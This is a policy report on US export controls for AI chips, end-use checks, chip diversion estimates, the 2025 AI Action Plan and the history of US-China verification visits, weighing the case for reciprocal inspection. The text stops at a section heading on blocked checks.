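# United States Export-Control Checks on AI Chips and the Prospect of Reciprocal Verification

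## Export controls, end-use checks and reciprocal verification

The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models. Anyone sending these chips to China, or to a growing list of other places, needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on commercial technology. Once the chips are abroad, BIS may send an officer to see whether they are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as declared. Officials call such a visit or inquiry an end-use check. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asks for closer monitoring of this kind.

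American officials inspect foreign warehouses and data centres, but no foreign official has a comparable right to inspect American data centres. Under reciprocal verification, each party would accept checks on its own conduct comparable to those it applies to the others, as states do in some arms-control treaties. Researchers have proposed building such a regime for AI with the tools that export enforcement already uses. Whether that could work depends on what an inspector can learn from a chip, who gives the inspector access, and why.

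### Why governments control the chips

The developer of a large model needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, the processing power that chips supply. Data and algorithms copy for almost nothing and cross a border in seconds. Chips are objects. They have serial numbers, they travel in crates, and a customs officer can count them. They also come from very few places. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to the Washington think tank CSIS in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. US technology underlies the design of the most advanced AI chips wherever the factory stands, and C4ADS, in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), points to the leverage this gives Washington over who obtains them. (C4ADS is a non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records.)

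The official reason for using that leverage is military. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security argues that access to enough compute lets a foreign company train and run models that could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. Following an executive order, that rule uses "Super Intelligence" wherever older rules used "Artificial Intelligence", so "SI semiconductors" in late 2026 means the same thing as AI chips in earlier years.

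The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, as it recounts in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and tightened them a year later. In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, and in July it lifted the restriction.

### Licences and the agency that grants them

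An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction. The exporter first works out whether one is needed, based on the item, destination, customer and intended use. The highest-performance chips bound for China have needed a licence since 2022, and BIS refuses applications by default, with some exceptions. On 19 November 2026, BIS extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of chips being diverted higher than normal. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the new requirement in those five countries, provided the exporter files reports.

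The applicant tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who will receive the chips and for what purpose, and BIS relies on those statements when it grants the licence. A false statement voids the licence from the day of issue, and BIS may revoke any licence in whole or in part. BIS can also attach conditions, such as limits on use, a duty to keep records or file reports, or the eventual return of the goods. BIS rules require the applicant to pass these conditions on to the buyer and the end user. A licence covers only the stated use and the stated users. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that it stopped writing this limit on most licences in 2014 because the regulations already impose it.

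The system therefore relies on written promises, and in an end-use check someone compares the paperwork with the machines on site. BIS has little money for these checks. Its total budget in mid-2025 was $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million, according to the think tank CNAS in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS estimated the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases at $140 million, compared with the $55 million BIS had to enforce export controls.

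### How US law follows a chip abroad

Unlike most export rules in most other countries, American rules continue to apply to an item after it has left the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* places under US jurisdiction everything inside the United States and every item of US origin "wherever located". It also covers a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. That share is 10 per cent for destinations under the tightest embargoes and 25 per cent for others, but there is no minimum for certain sensitive goods.

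A fourth route to US jurisdiction matters most for AI chips, because the factories that make them are mainly in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rules, an item made entirely abroad can fall under US jurisdiction if its maker used specified American technology or software, or a plant that depends on them. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide reach of the advanced-chip version.

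If a firm in Malaysia lawfully buys a server full of such chips and then sells it to a company in Vietnam, US law treats the sale as a "reexport". A sale to a buyer within Malaysia is an "in-country transfer". Either sale can need an American licence, even if no American takes part. Since November 2026, a data centre has also needed a licence if it begins to supply large amounts of compute over a network to companies headquartered in China, even if the server does not change hands and regardless of what the data centre was doing when the chips arrived.

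US jurisdiction over a chip does not give American officials the right to enter the building that houses it. An American officer in Malaysia, for example, has no police powers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has committed its officials abroad to acting consistently with the host country's laws "to the extent possible". The United States relies instead on its control over supply. It can refuse the next licence or bar a company from American technology. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system. Foreign consent to American checks is often real, but the party giving it usually wants more chips.

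### Diversion and its scale

Diversion means moving a controlled item to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. Nobody knows how many AI chips have gone to China this way. The evidence, from strongest to weakest, consists of documents, criminal charges and statistical models, and the weaker evidence gives larger estimates.

Documentary evidence gives the lowest figures for restricted chips reaching China. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026) reported on its review of Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, often within large orders for other equipment. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These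 sums are tiny compared with the trade as a whole, but C4ADS thinks they almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips named in the records.

In the same report, C4ADS says that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS raises the possibility that the company is Chinese-owned but does not show that the chips went to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's own inventory of the company's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000, and the gap is a reason for suspicion.

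Prosecutors have alleged diversion on a similar scale. In March 2026 they charged three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang of its Taiwan office, and outside broker Ting-Wei Sun. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers in its own name, with false papers showing it as the end user, and the manufacturer delivered them through Taiwan. A logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, while thousands of non-working replicas took their place in the warehouses for inspectors to find.

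The buyer in this scheme purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The indictment states that most of what the buyer ordered ended up there, but the department gives no figure for the rest of the diverted servers. News reports tend to give the full $2.5 billion as the amount diverted. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. The Justice Department has also charged three other people with using Thai companies as the supposed buyers of servers meant for China. In August 2026,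 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over server exports, including one from Nvidia, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

The total number of smuggled chips can only be estimated with models. In June 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers took press reports of known cases, guessed at the uncertain quantities (the number of front companies and the size of their orders) and ran the calculation many times with different random guesses. In the median result, smuggled chips would have supplied about a tenth of the computing power China acquired that year for training models. CNAS states that this is an extrapolation and that nobody has counted the chips.

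In a newer and higher estimate, from April 2026, Epoch AI put the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly a third of all China's compute. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. It added up public allegations of chips being diverted from legitimate channels and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively.

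That agreement offers limited reassurance, because the grey-market estimate borrows much of its method and several of its inputs from CNAS. The other estimate draws on Epoch's list of allegations, in which Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the computing power, though Epoch's model allows that none of the Megaspeed chips may have reached China. Epoch's figure of about a quarter for the share of smuggling that comes to light is based on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Still, even the low end of the range is a great many chips. It is reasonable to conclude that diversion has been large, and that the United States cannot estimate its size to within a factor of five.

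### Enforcement and treaty verification

Officials may send someone to count chips either to enforce export controls or to verify a treaty. In enforcing export controls, they want to know whether an item reached a forbidden user, while in verifying a treaty, they want to know whether every party, including their own country, is following a shared rule.

Suppose a company in Malaysia has bought 10,000 chips under a licence that forbids resale to China. An American officer visits, counts 10,000 chips and matches their serial numbers to the seller's records. This is a good result for enforcement, because it shows that the company still had all the chips on the day of the visit. Now suppose the United States and China had agreed never to use more than 100,000 such chips to train a single model. The same check would provide almost no evidence of whether either country was keeping the agreement.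 The officer would not learn what the chips were computing or for whom, and nobody would have counted the chips in the United States or China. China would also have no particular reason to believe the result, since only Americans saw it.

One difficulty is that a treaty inspector could not always rely on a sales record, which told the officer in Malaysia what number to expect. The inspector would need a declared total for each country and a way to find chips missing from the declaration. American export records don't cover chips that Huawei designs and sells in China, or chips that never leave the United States. Verifying how chips are used is harder still. CSIS observes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor from the same location. US export enforcement has begun to face this problem too, now that the rules cover remote access.

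The two activities also differ in who can change the rules. The Commerce Department published a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, announced in May that it would drop the scheme, and formally removed it in November 2026. Foreign governments had no vote in these decisions, whereas parties to a treaty would have to negotiate such a change or withdraw. The same institution could still do both kinds of work. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its mission, at the end of *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), as ensuring "an effective export control and treaty compliance system".

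Five questions bring out how far a given check is from a reciprocal one:

1. Who is checked? It may be a buyer, a seller, a data centre or a whole state, and the inspecting state may or may not be on the list.
2. Who checks? A national official, a company's auditor and an international inspector can look at the same machine and carry very different weight with a rival government.
3. What is learned? Presence, ownership and use are separate facts.
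4. On what legal basis, or by whose consent?
5. What does the checked party receive? This could be chips, a faster licence, or a matching right to inspect the other side.

In the Super Micro case, the manufacturer's auditors inspected a buyer in Southeast Asia in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer did so later. They were checking whether the servers were in the warehouse, and according to the indictment, the defendants had arranged to mislead them. US law covered the servers wherever they went, but the buyer rented the warehouse, which was on foreign soil. The buyer stood to gain more servers by cooperating, and Epoch AI notes that BIS did at some point put a hold on shipments to it. The inspections gave neither the buyer nor its government any right to inspect servers in the United States.

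## What the 2025 AI Action Plan says about checking chips

On 23 July 2025, a month before Super Micro's auditors visited that warehouse, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in which it asked for more checks of the same kind. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, signing as national security adviser. They describe the plan's contents as recommendations the administration can carry out in the near term. It isn't a law, and several of its recommendations are only for agencies to explore an idea. Its three pillars cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and chip checks take up about half a page of the third.

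### The two enforcement recommendations

The White House justifies the checks by arguing that advanced compute brings economic growth and new military capabilities, so denying it to foreign adversaries is a matter of national security. It says the government should therefore look for "creative approaches" to enforcement.

The first recommendation concerns location verification, meaning any method of confirming where a chip is after its sale. The Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council would work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to ensure that advanced chips "are not in countries of concern". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), told its clients that the Commerce Department was to identify features to "impose" on chips, which goes further than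 the plan's call to "explore" them. The White House did not ask for a mandate, choose a technique, set a deadline or say who would receive the location data.

The goal is also narrow, because confirming that a chip is outside the countries of concern does not show who owns or uses it. The plan does not list these countries, though China is the only rival it names.

The sentence does not limit the features to exported chips. A manufacturer might well put the same feature into every unit, including those it sells in Virginia. Checking chips located in Virginia would not serve the stated purpose, because Virginia is not in a country of concern.

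Under the second recommendation, the Commerce Department would start a new effort with intelligence officials to find where diversion is happening, partly by following developments in AI hardware. It could then use the findings to increase end-use monitoring in high-risk countries, especially those without a resident export control officer, the BIS official who carries out end-use checks abroad. Most countries have no such officer. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026), the California congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove counted 11 of them in 2025, often covering several countries each. In fiscal year 2024, BIS officers made over 1,400 checks in 60 countries, for all kinds of controlled goods.

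Under both recommendations, the United States would check chips that are abroad. A visit needs some cooperation from the people in the building, but intelligence work may not. The White House does not say whether a host government would see any of the results.

### Chips for allies, and pressure on them

The third pillar opens with an offer to export the whole range of American AI technology, from chips to applications, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". The White House worries that countries unable to buy American technology will turn to American rivals. Federal agencies would help arrange deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", so buyers would accept conditions approved by Washington in return for chips. The plan doesn't define these requirements, but Crowell & Moring expected them to resemble those that came up during President Trump's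 trip to the Middle East that spring.

President Trump signed an executive order on these exports the same day. Under *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the Commerce Department had 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program and invite proposals from groups of companies. Each proposal must cover:

- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing data
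- AI models
- security measures
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

The companies must also name the countries they want to sell to and explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. Winning proposals get priority access to federal support, such as loans, loan guarantees and insurance against political risk.

The order leaves the export controls in place. Every proposal must comply with them, with US policies on end users and with BIS guidance. It adds no new inspection duty and does not require location features. However, a consortium must disclose who will own and operate the machines before it receives support, and that information could help someone plan a check later.

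The White House is also pressing allies to adopt American controls and not to "backfill", which means selling China what American firms may no longer sell. If allies do backfill, it recommends using the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule already brings Taiwanese-made AI chips under US jurisdiction. It is a family of rules, each specifying the products it covers, the link to American technology that triggers it, and the destinations or buyers it applies to. For example, Dutch law might allow a Dutch company to sell China a chipmaking machine built in the Netherlands with American software. If BIS writes a rule covering that type of machine and that destination, the company also needs an American licence, which BIS can refuse. If the company ships the machine without one, it risks penalties and the loss of American supplies.

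A secondary tariff is a tax on imports from one country because of its dealings with another. If South Korea, for example, let its firms fill Chinese orders that American firms had to refuse, the United States could raise the duty on South Korean cars. The Foreign Direct Product Rule puts pressure on the company making the sale, while a secondary tariff also hurts exporters who have nothing to do with chips and may complain to their own government. The White House names secondary tariffs as a tool but doesn't give a rate or say what would trigger them.

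For the longer run, the White House wants "plurilateral" controls, agreed among a chosen group of countries, and recommends avoiding "the sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". The arrangements would cover current American controls and "all future controls", so partners would be committing to rules that Washington had not yet written. Elsewhere the plan is slightly more reciprocal, since allies would help develop new controls and governments would share information about how they protect technology. It does not extend this reciprocity to inspections.

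The AI Action Plan objects that too many AI governance efforts by the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and similar bodies have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for surveillance. It still recommends arguing for American positions inside these bodies, and its advice to avoid "sole reliance" on treaty bodies leaves them some role.

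### What the White House proposes at home

Inside the United States, the plan calls for officials to test AI models and help companies build data centres. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would work "in partnership with frontier AI developers" to test frontier models, the most capable ones, for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House reasons that because America leads in AI, the dangers of American models preview those of the models adversaries will have later. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not how many chips a company owns or what else it is running on them.

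The White House wants to speed up data centre construction by exempting more projects from lengthy environmental review, expanding a federal fast track for permits and opening federal land to builders. It also suggests exploring a nationwide water permit that would not require builders to notify the government before construction, which would remove one source of advance information about new sites.

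The AI Action Plan also states that domestic AI infrastructure should be free of information technology from foreign adversaries, including software and relevant hardware. The White House wrote this passage with suppliers in mind, but it also bears on any future inspection, because a Chinese-built monitoring device in an American data centre would be hard to reconcile with it.

The White House supports some compulsory checks at home. It wants federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It wants this requirement to be enforced rather than left to "voluntary attestation". It proposes nothing similar for the owners of American data centres.

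### What the plan leaves out

The plan does not provide for foreign or international officials to visit an American data centre. It also does not propose that the United States declare its stock of advanced chips to another state or negotiate a limit on compute with China. It does not discuss whether chip checks should be reciprocal.

The AI Action Plan lists near-term tasks for federal agencies, and no agency could set up a reciprocal verification regime by itself, so the plan should not be read as refusing one. This administration or a later one could negotiate such a regime without contradicting what the plan says about location verification. But agencies could carry out every recommendation in the plan without giving foreign governments any new way to check American compute.

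### The case for one-way checks, and the objection

The administration's case is scattered across the plan and later testimony, and it is stronger when put together. It starts from the purpose of the controls, which is to keep certain chips from certain foreign users. The rule does not limit how many chips an American company may own, so a foreign inspector in Texas would have no violation to look for. In this view, checking foreign users does not oblige the United States to accept inspections in return.

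Officials can also point to evasion. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that violators exploit the small number of enforcement staff and hide behind increasingly complex international networks (*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). At the same hearing, Bill Huizenga cited a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips (*South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). His evidence is a secondhand news report, but the Super Micro case more firmly supports the general concern about evasion.

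Checks can also benefit buyers. Without them, the cautious course would be to refuse more sales. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its November 2026 rule, it said it aimed to promote American technology worldwide for legitimate commerce while preventing uses that threaten national security. If checks give officials enough confidence to approve a sale, an honest buyer in Jakarta, who orders American chips voluntarily, is better off with them.

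Supporters of one-way checks could make two practical arguments that are not in the plan. The United States can attach a condition to a sale this year, whereas a treaty might take many years to negotiate. Mutual inspection would also bring officials from a rival state into buildings that hold valuable models and perhaps military work. These difficulties make one-way checks easier to start with, though they do not show that reciprocity is impossible.

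The plan's case for export enforcement is persuasive, but it offers nothing to a government that worries about the United States. At the front of the plan, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A Chinese official reading this will want to know how much compute the United States has and what it is training, which more inspectors in Malaysia cannot reveal.

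America's partners also lack assurance that they will keep access to American AI. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (Wilson Center, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted access by non-US persons to a new model from the American developer Anthropic, after the company's partners found ways around its safeguards. There may have been good reason for the restriction, but passing every American check on its chips would not have guaranteed a country continued access.

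How much this objection matters depends on what the United States wants from other states. To keep chips away from the Chinese military, it needs cooperation from sellers and host countries, but not China's trust. If it ever wants China to limit the size of training runs, it will probably have to show that American companies are keeping to the limit too. The plan does not prepare for that, except perhaps unintentionally, since a location feature built into every chip would work as well in Virginia as in Malaysia.

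### What agencies have done since

The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, reviewed the plan's 103 recommendations using public evidence up to 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public administrative step, such as publishing guidance, for seven, had partly implemented 54, and was working on nine. There was too little public evidence to judge the other 33.

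There is little public sign of a result on location verification. In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, still called it a "key proposal" for strengthening enforcement. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, did not mention it in his prepared testimony to Congress that July, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). This is weak evidence of inaction, since officials can explore an idea with chipmakers without announcing it. Congress has meanwhile considered making location checks compulsory. In November 2026 the Chip Security Act was a candidate for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

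The goal of keeping chips out of countries of concern has also become more complicated. Legis1, an outlet that covers Congress, reports that the July hearing brought the first official confirmation that Nvidia's H200 chips had begun shipping to China. If officials find an H200 in Shanghai, its location alone no longer proves a violation, because it may have been part of an approved sale, and they have to know whether it was.

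The record on end-use monitoring consists mostly of budget requests. A month before the plan came out, Kessler asked Congress for money to raise the number of export control officers abroad from 12 to 30 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). The request for the whole agency was $303 million. Congress raised the budget by 23 per cent to $235 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Kamlager-Dove in *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*. Peters still told Congress in February 2026 that enforcement resources were "spread thin".

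In July 2026 Kessler asked for $301 million for enforcement alone, up from $122 million, and for 65 enforcement officials abroad instead of 25. The 25 may include staff other than export control officers, so the figure doesn't show that the number of those officers had already doubled since the plan. *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, on the legal-news site Mondaq, describes the 40 additional posts as export control officers who would strengthen end-use monitoring. Kamlager-Dove had proposed a law in June requiring at least 30 officers at American embassies and consulates for five years. Either proposal would fit the plan closely, but officers won't be sent abroad on the strength of a request or a proposed law alone.

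Kessler and Peters did not mention the joint effort with intelligence officials in their prepared testimony, but such work is often secret, so little can be inferred from the omission. The clearest sign that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is concentrating on high-risk countries is the November 2026 licensing rule for Malaysia and four other countries. Although the plan put the Commerce Department in charge of the enforcement effort, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

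**Alliances and allied controls.** The administration has pursued cooperation among selected countries through Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI and its supply chains. At its second summit, in June 2026, 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity, and the agenda included infrastructure security and common standards, according to the Wilson Center. Progress on shared export controls is harder to see. The following month, Representative Young Kim was still asking Kessler about efforts to align controls on chipmaking equipment with allies, according to her office (2026). However, the November rule includes a threat much like the plan's secondary tariffs. Besides import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, the Bureau of Industry and Security may impose temporary export bans on foreign persons who take part in it.

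The Commerce Department set up the AI export programme and reported 78 applications. By late August 2026 it had not publicly named a priority package, and the Wilson Center found no public financing commitment for one. There was therefore no completed deal to show what the "U.S.-approved security requirements" meant in practice.

At home, agencies have acted on both permits and model testing. A data-centre project in Richmond was the first to enter the federal fast track for permits, followed by one in Ohio. CAISI has published evaluations of several AI models, including a preliminary evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Wilson Center names three of the models, all Chinese: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

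## On-site end-use visits, from supercomputers to AI chips

The White House wants more end-use monitoring. Officials began checking on exported computers decades ago, long before large AI models existed, so there is a record to judge the method by.

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, officials assess whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, they go to see the goods.

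### How a visit works

BIS analysts called export compliance specialists choose the sites. They look for risky shipments in shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports, and a supervisor approves their choices. Eight specialists did this work for fiscal years 2022 and 2023, mostly by searching millions of records by hand, according to the *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) by the Office of Inspector General, the Commerce Department's internal auditor. One specialist considered shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back five years. Most did not know about, or did not use, the BIS document that defines a high-risk shipment.

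The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the visiting officer arranges a date with help from the US embassy. Host governments differ in how much control they want over the checks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared several in *Export Controls* (2004). Hong Kong and Russia did not ask the Commerce Department to announce its checks, although some Russian state bodies wanted advance clearance. China made American officials follow a set protocol and, according to Commerce officials, limited the number of checks each year.

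Before the trip, the specialist tries to get the exporter's paperwork, including the licence with its conditions, the invoice, the shipping documents and, if possible, a photograph of the goods. At the site, the officer compares the papers with the equipment and asks how the company uses it. With AI servers, the officer would read the serial numbers off the machines. BIS special agents, who investigate export violations in the United States, make some of the visits, but GAO notes that they cannot investigate during them.

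Afterwards the officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision:

- **Favourable:** the company has the item and is using it as the licence and the regulations require.
- **Unfavourable:** there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorised use or diversion.
- **Unverified:** the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or nobody could find it.

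After an unfavourable rating, the specialist should open a preliminary investigation and put the company on an internal watch list, so that licensing staff look more closely at its next application. An unverified company should also go on the watch list, and BIS may then add it to a public Unverified List. Exporters must keep extra records on sales to a listed company and can no longer use certain licensing exemptions, so a company that turns an officer away risks its future supplies.

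BIS has not always followed up on incomplete checks. Its officers attempted 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in those two years and could not complete 94. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that specialists had left 15 of the parties involved off the watch list and had added another 19 only after the auditors asked. One company supposedly based in Hong Kong had no premises there and ignored the request for a check. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

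### Officers, countries and checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. Export control officers stationed at embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of the total. If there were 11 of these officers, the number Kamlager-Dove gave in February 2026, each averaged about 147 checks, or roughly three a week. The checks covered every kind of controlled product. Pairs of special agents fly out from the United States to cover some of the countries the officers can't reach.

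The officers' postings leave large gaps. Kevin Kurland (2024), then a deputy head of export enforcement at BIS, told the Senate in *Improving Export Controls Enforcement* that Beijing and Frankfurt had two officers each, and Dubai, Helsinki, Hong Kong, Istanbul, New Delhi, Singapore and Taipei had one each. Of the five countries that BIS singled out as diversion risks in November 2026, only Singapore had a resident officer on Kurland's list.

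Limited funding explains some of this, even though BIS has grown. GAO reported in June 2025 that the agency's funding had roughly doubled since fiscal year 2013 and its funded positions had risen from 403 to 585. Kessler wants to expand the enforcement unit alone from 299 positions to 669.

More officers alone would not fix the paperwork. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed 642 post-shipment checs that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 through 2024. It found 99 still open in the agency's system. BIS had never carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, and BIS has since agreed to monitor its checks more closely.

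BIS has been less willing to decide how many checks it needs. The inspector general recommended that it determine a sufficient number for high-risk shipments, but BIS refused, arguing that a target would push staff to rush. The inspector general replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual plan. The inspector general has the stronger argument, because without an estimate of how many checks are needed, Congress cannot tell whether 30 officers would be enough or even 65 would be too few.

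### Supercomputers and the first computer checks

In the 1980s, the US government worried about exports of supercomputers, which a buyer could use to forecast the weather or to help design a nuclear weapon. So few existed that governments negotiated over single machines. In 1987 the United States agreed to sell India a Cray X-MP for monsoon forecasting. It offered a less powerful model than India had asked for, and India accepted restrictions on who could use the machine and for what purpose.

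Case-by-case negotiation became impractical as powerful computers grew cheaper and more common. In the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 1998, Congress set a threshold of 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. It required the Commerce Department to verify, after shipment, every computer above that threshold that went to a group of countries including China, India and Russia, rather than only those whose sale looked suspicious.

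Checks in China began after President Clinton's visit to Beijing in June 1998. In October 2000 the Commerce Department announced that it had completed its 100th check there, counting all kinds of products, and called this a good sign of cooperation. But according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), a report on remarks by Commerce Under Secretary Kenneth Juster, the Chinese had for years frustrated American teams trying to check on computers and other technology. Both accounts may be accurate, since China could have delayed or refused many other visits while allowing 100 in a little over two years.

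GAO's 2004 report is the best evidence of what such visits could establish. From fiscal year 2000 to 2002, the Commerce Department approved 7,680 licences for exports to China, India, Russia and other "countries of concern". It completed 428 post-shipment checks, equal to about 6 per cent of the number of licences. American officials rated 82 per cent of the checks favourable, but agents gave 62 favourable ratings without seeing the item. They gave 57 after visiting only the importer, who was not the end user. In Russia, GAO found that agents went to check a set of thermal cameras when all but one were away being demonstrated to customers, and accepted the company's word for the rest.

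Many buyers had also never seen their licence conditions. Of 25 companies that GAO visited or spoke to, only five had a copy, and nine said American officials had not asked about compliance.

Computers were among the easier things to inspect. About two-thirds of the agents who answered GAO's survey found it easy to assess licence conditions for digital computers, but about three-quarters gave a less confident answer for information systems, including software. The difference makes sense because the work a computer does can change in seconds without the machine being moved. For example, a weather office could run forecasts during the inspection and weapons calculations that night.

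One standard licence condition of the time forbade connecting equipment to a wide-area network without American permission, an early attempt to control remote access. Visits were a poor way to enforce it, because an officer could look for a network cable, but someone could plug one in as soon as the officer left.

With enough preparation, visits could sometimes verify how exported equipment was being used. In February 2003 the Commerce and Defense departments assembled a team of engineers to check chipmaking equipment at a company in China. The engineers spent a day studying the equipment and how to tell whether the company was using it as the licence required. They then examined it and concluded that the company had complied. A comparable team checking an AI data centre would need people who can interpret records of computing jobs, and the owner would have to be willing to share those records.

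The Commerce Department objected that GAO expected too much of the visits, which were only one part of its compliance system. GAO replied that the department, in its own guidance, had called them the first line of defence against illegal transfers after export. GAO accepted that the possibility of a visit might deter some violations. However, Commerce officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had started with a visit, which suggests that the visits produced little direct evidence against violators.

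### The 2004 understanding with China

In April 2004 the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce exchanged letters establishing the End-Use Visit Understanding, which set out procedures for these visits and a way to consult each other when problems arose. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to increase confidence that the intended recipients were using American goods for the intended purposes. During the talks, a Chinese official had told GAO that the deal would expand the range of items open to checks. By October, Juster was describing the visits as more routine.

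The Chinese ministry also gained a larger formal role in the trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) required an end-user statement from the ministry for most licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000. The ministry would therefore vouch for a buyer before the sale, and American officials might later need its cooperation to check whether the statement was true.

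The understanding did not end the disputes. In a joint review two years later, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) published, both sides said that "full implementation" of the understanding was essential to civilian high-technology trade. This wording suggests that the understanding was not yet working fully.

Another dispute concerned the Validated End-User programme, which BIS created in the 2007 rule so that approved companies in China could receive some controlled goods without a separate licence for each order. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms, an American group, alleged that two of the first five approved companies had ties to the Chinese military. The US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China* reports that criticism from both countries nearly ended the programme at the end of 2008, and that the Chinese ministry agreed in early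 2009 to allow BIS site visits.

The Validated End-User programme came closer to an exchange than most end-use checks, because companies accepted visits in return for easier access to American goods. But the United States could withdraw that access on its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists a September 2025 rule revoking Validated End-User authorisations in China.

China does not appear to have gained a matching right in the United States. The American accounts of the 2004 understanding describe checks on American exports to China but no Chinese visits to buyers or computer owners in the United States, and the later joint review shows no sign of such a right. China got a forum for complaints, the prospect of more high-technology trade and some control over when Americans could visit. That control proved important, because China could stop the checks by not scheduling them.

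### The October 2022 policy on blocked checks

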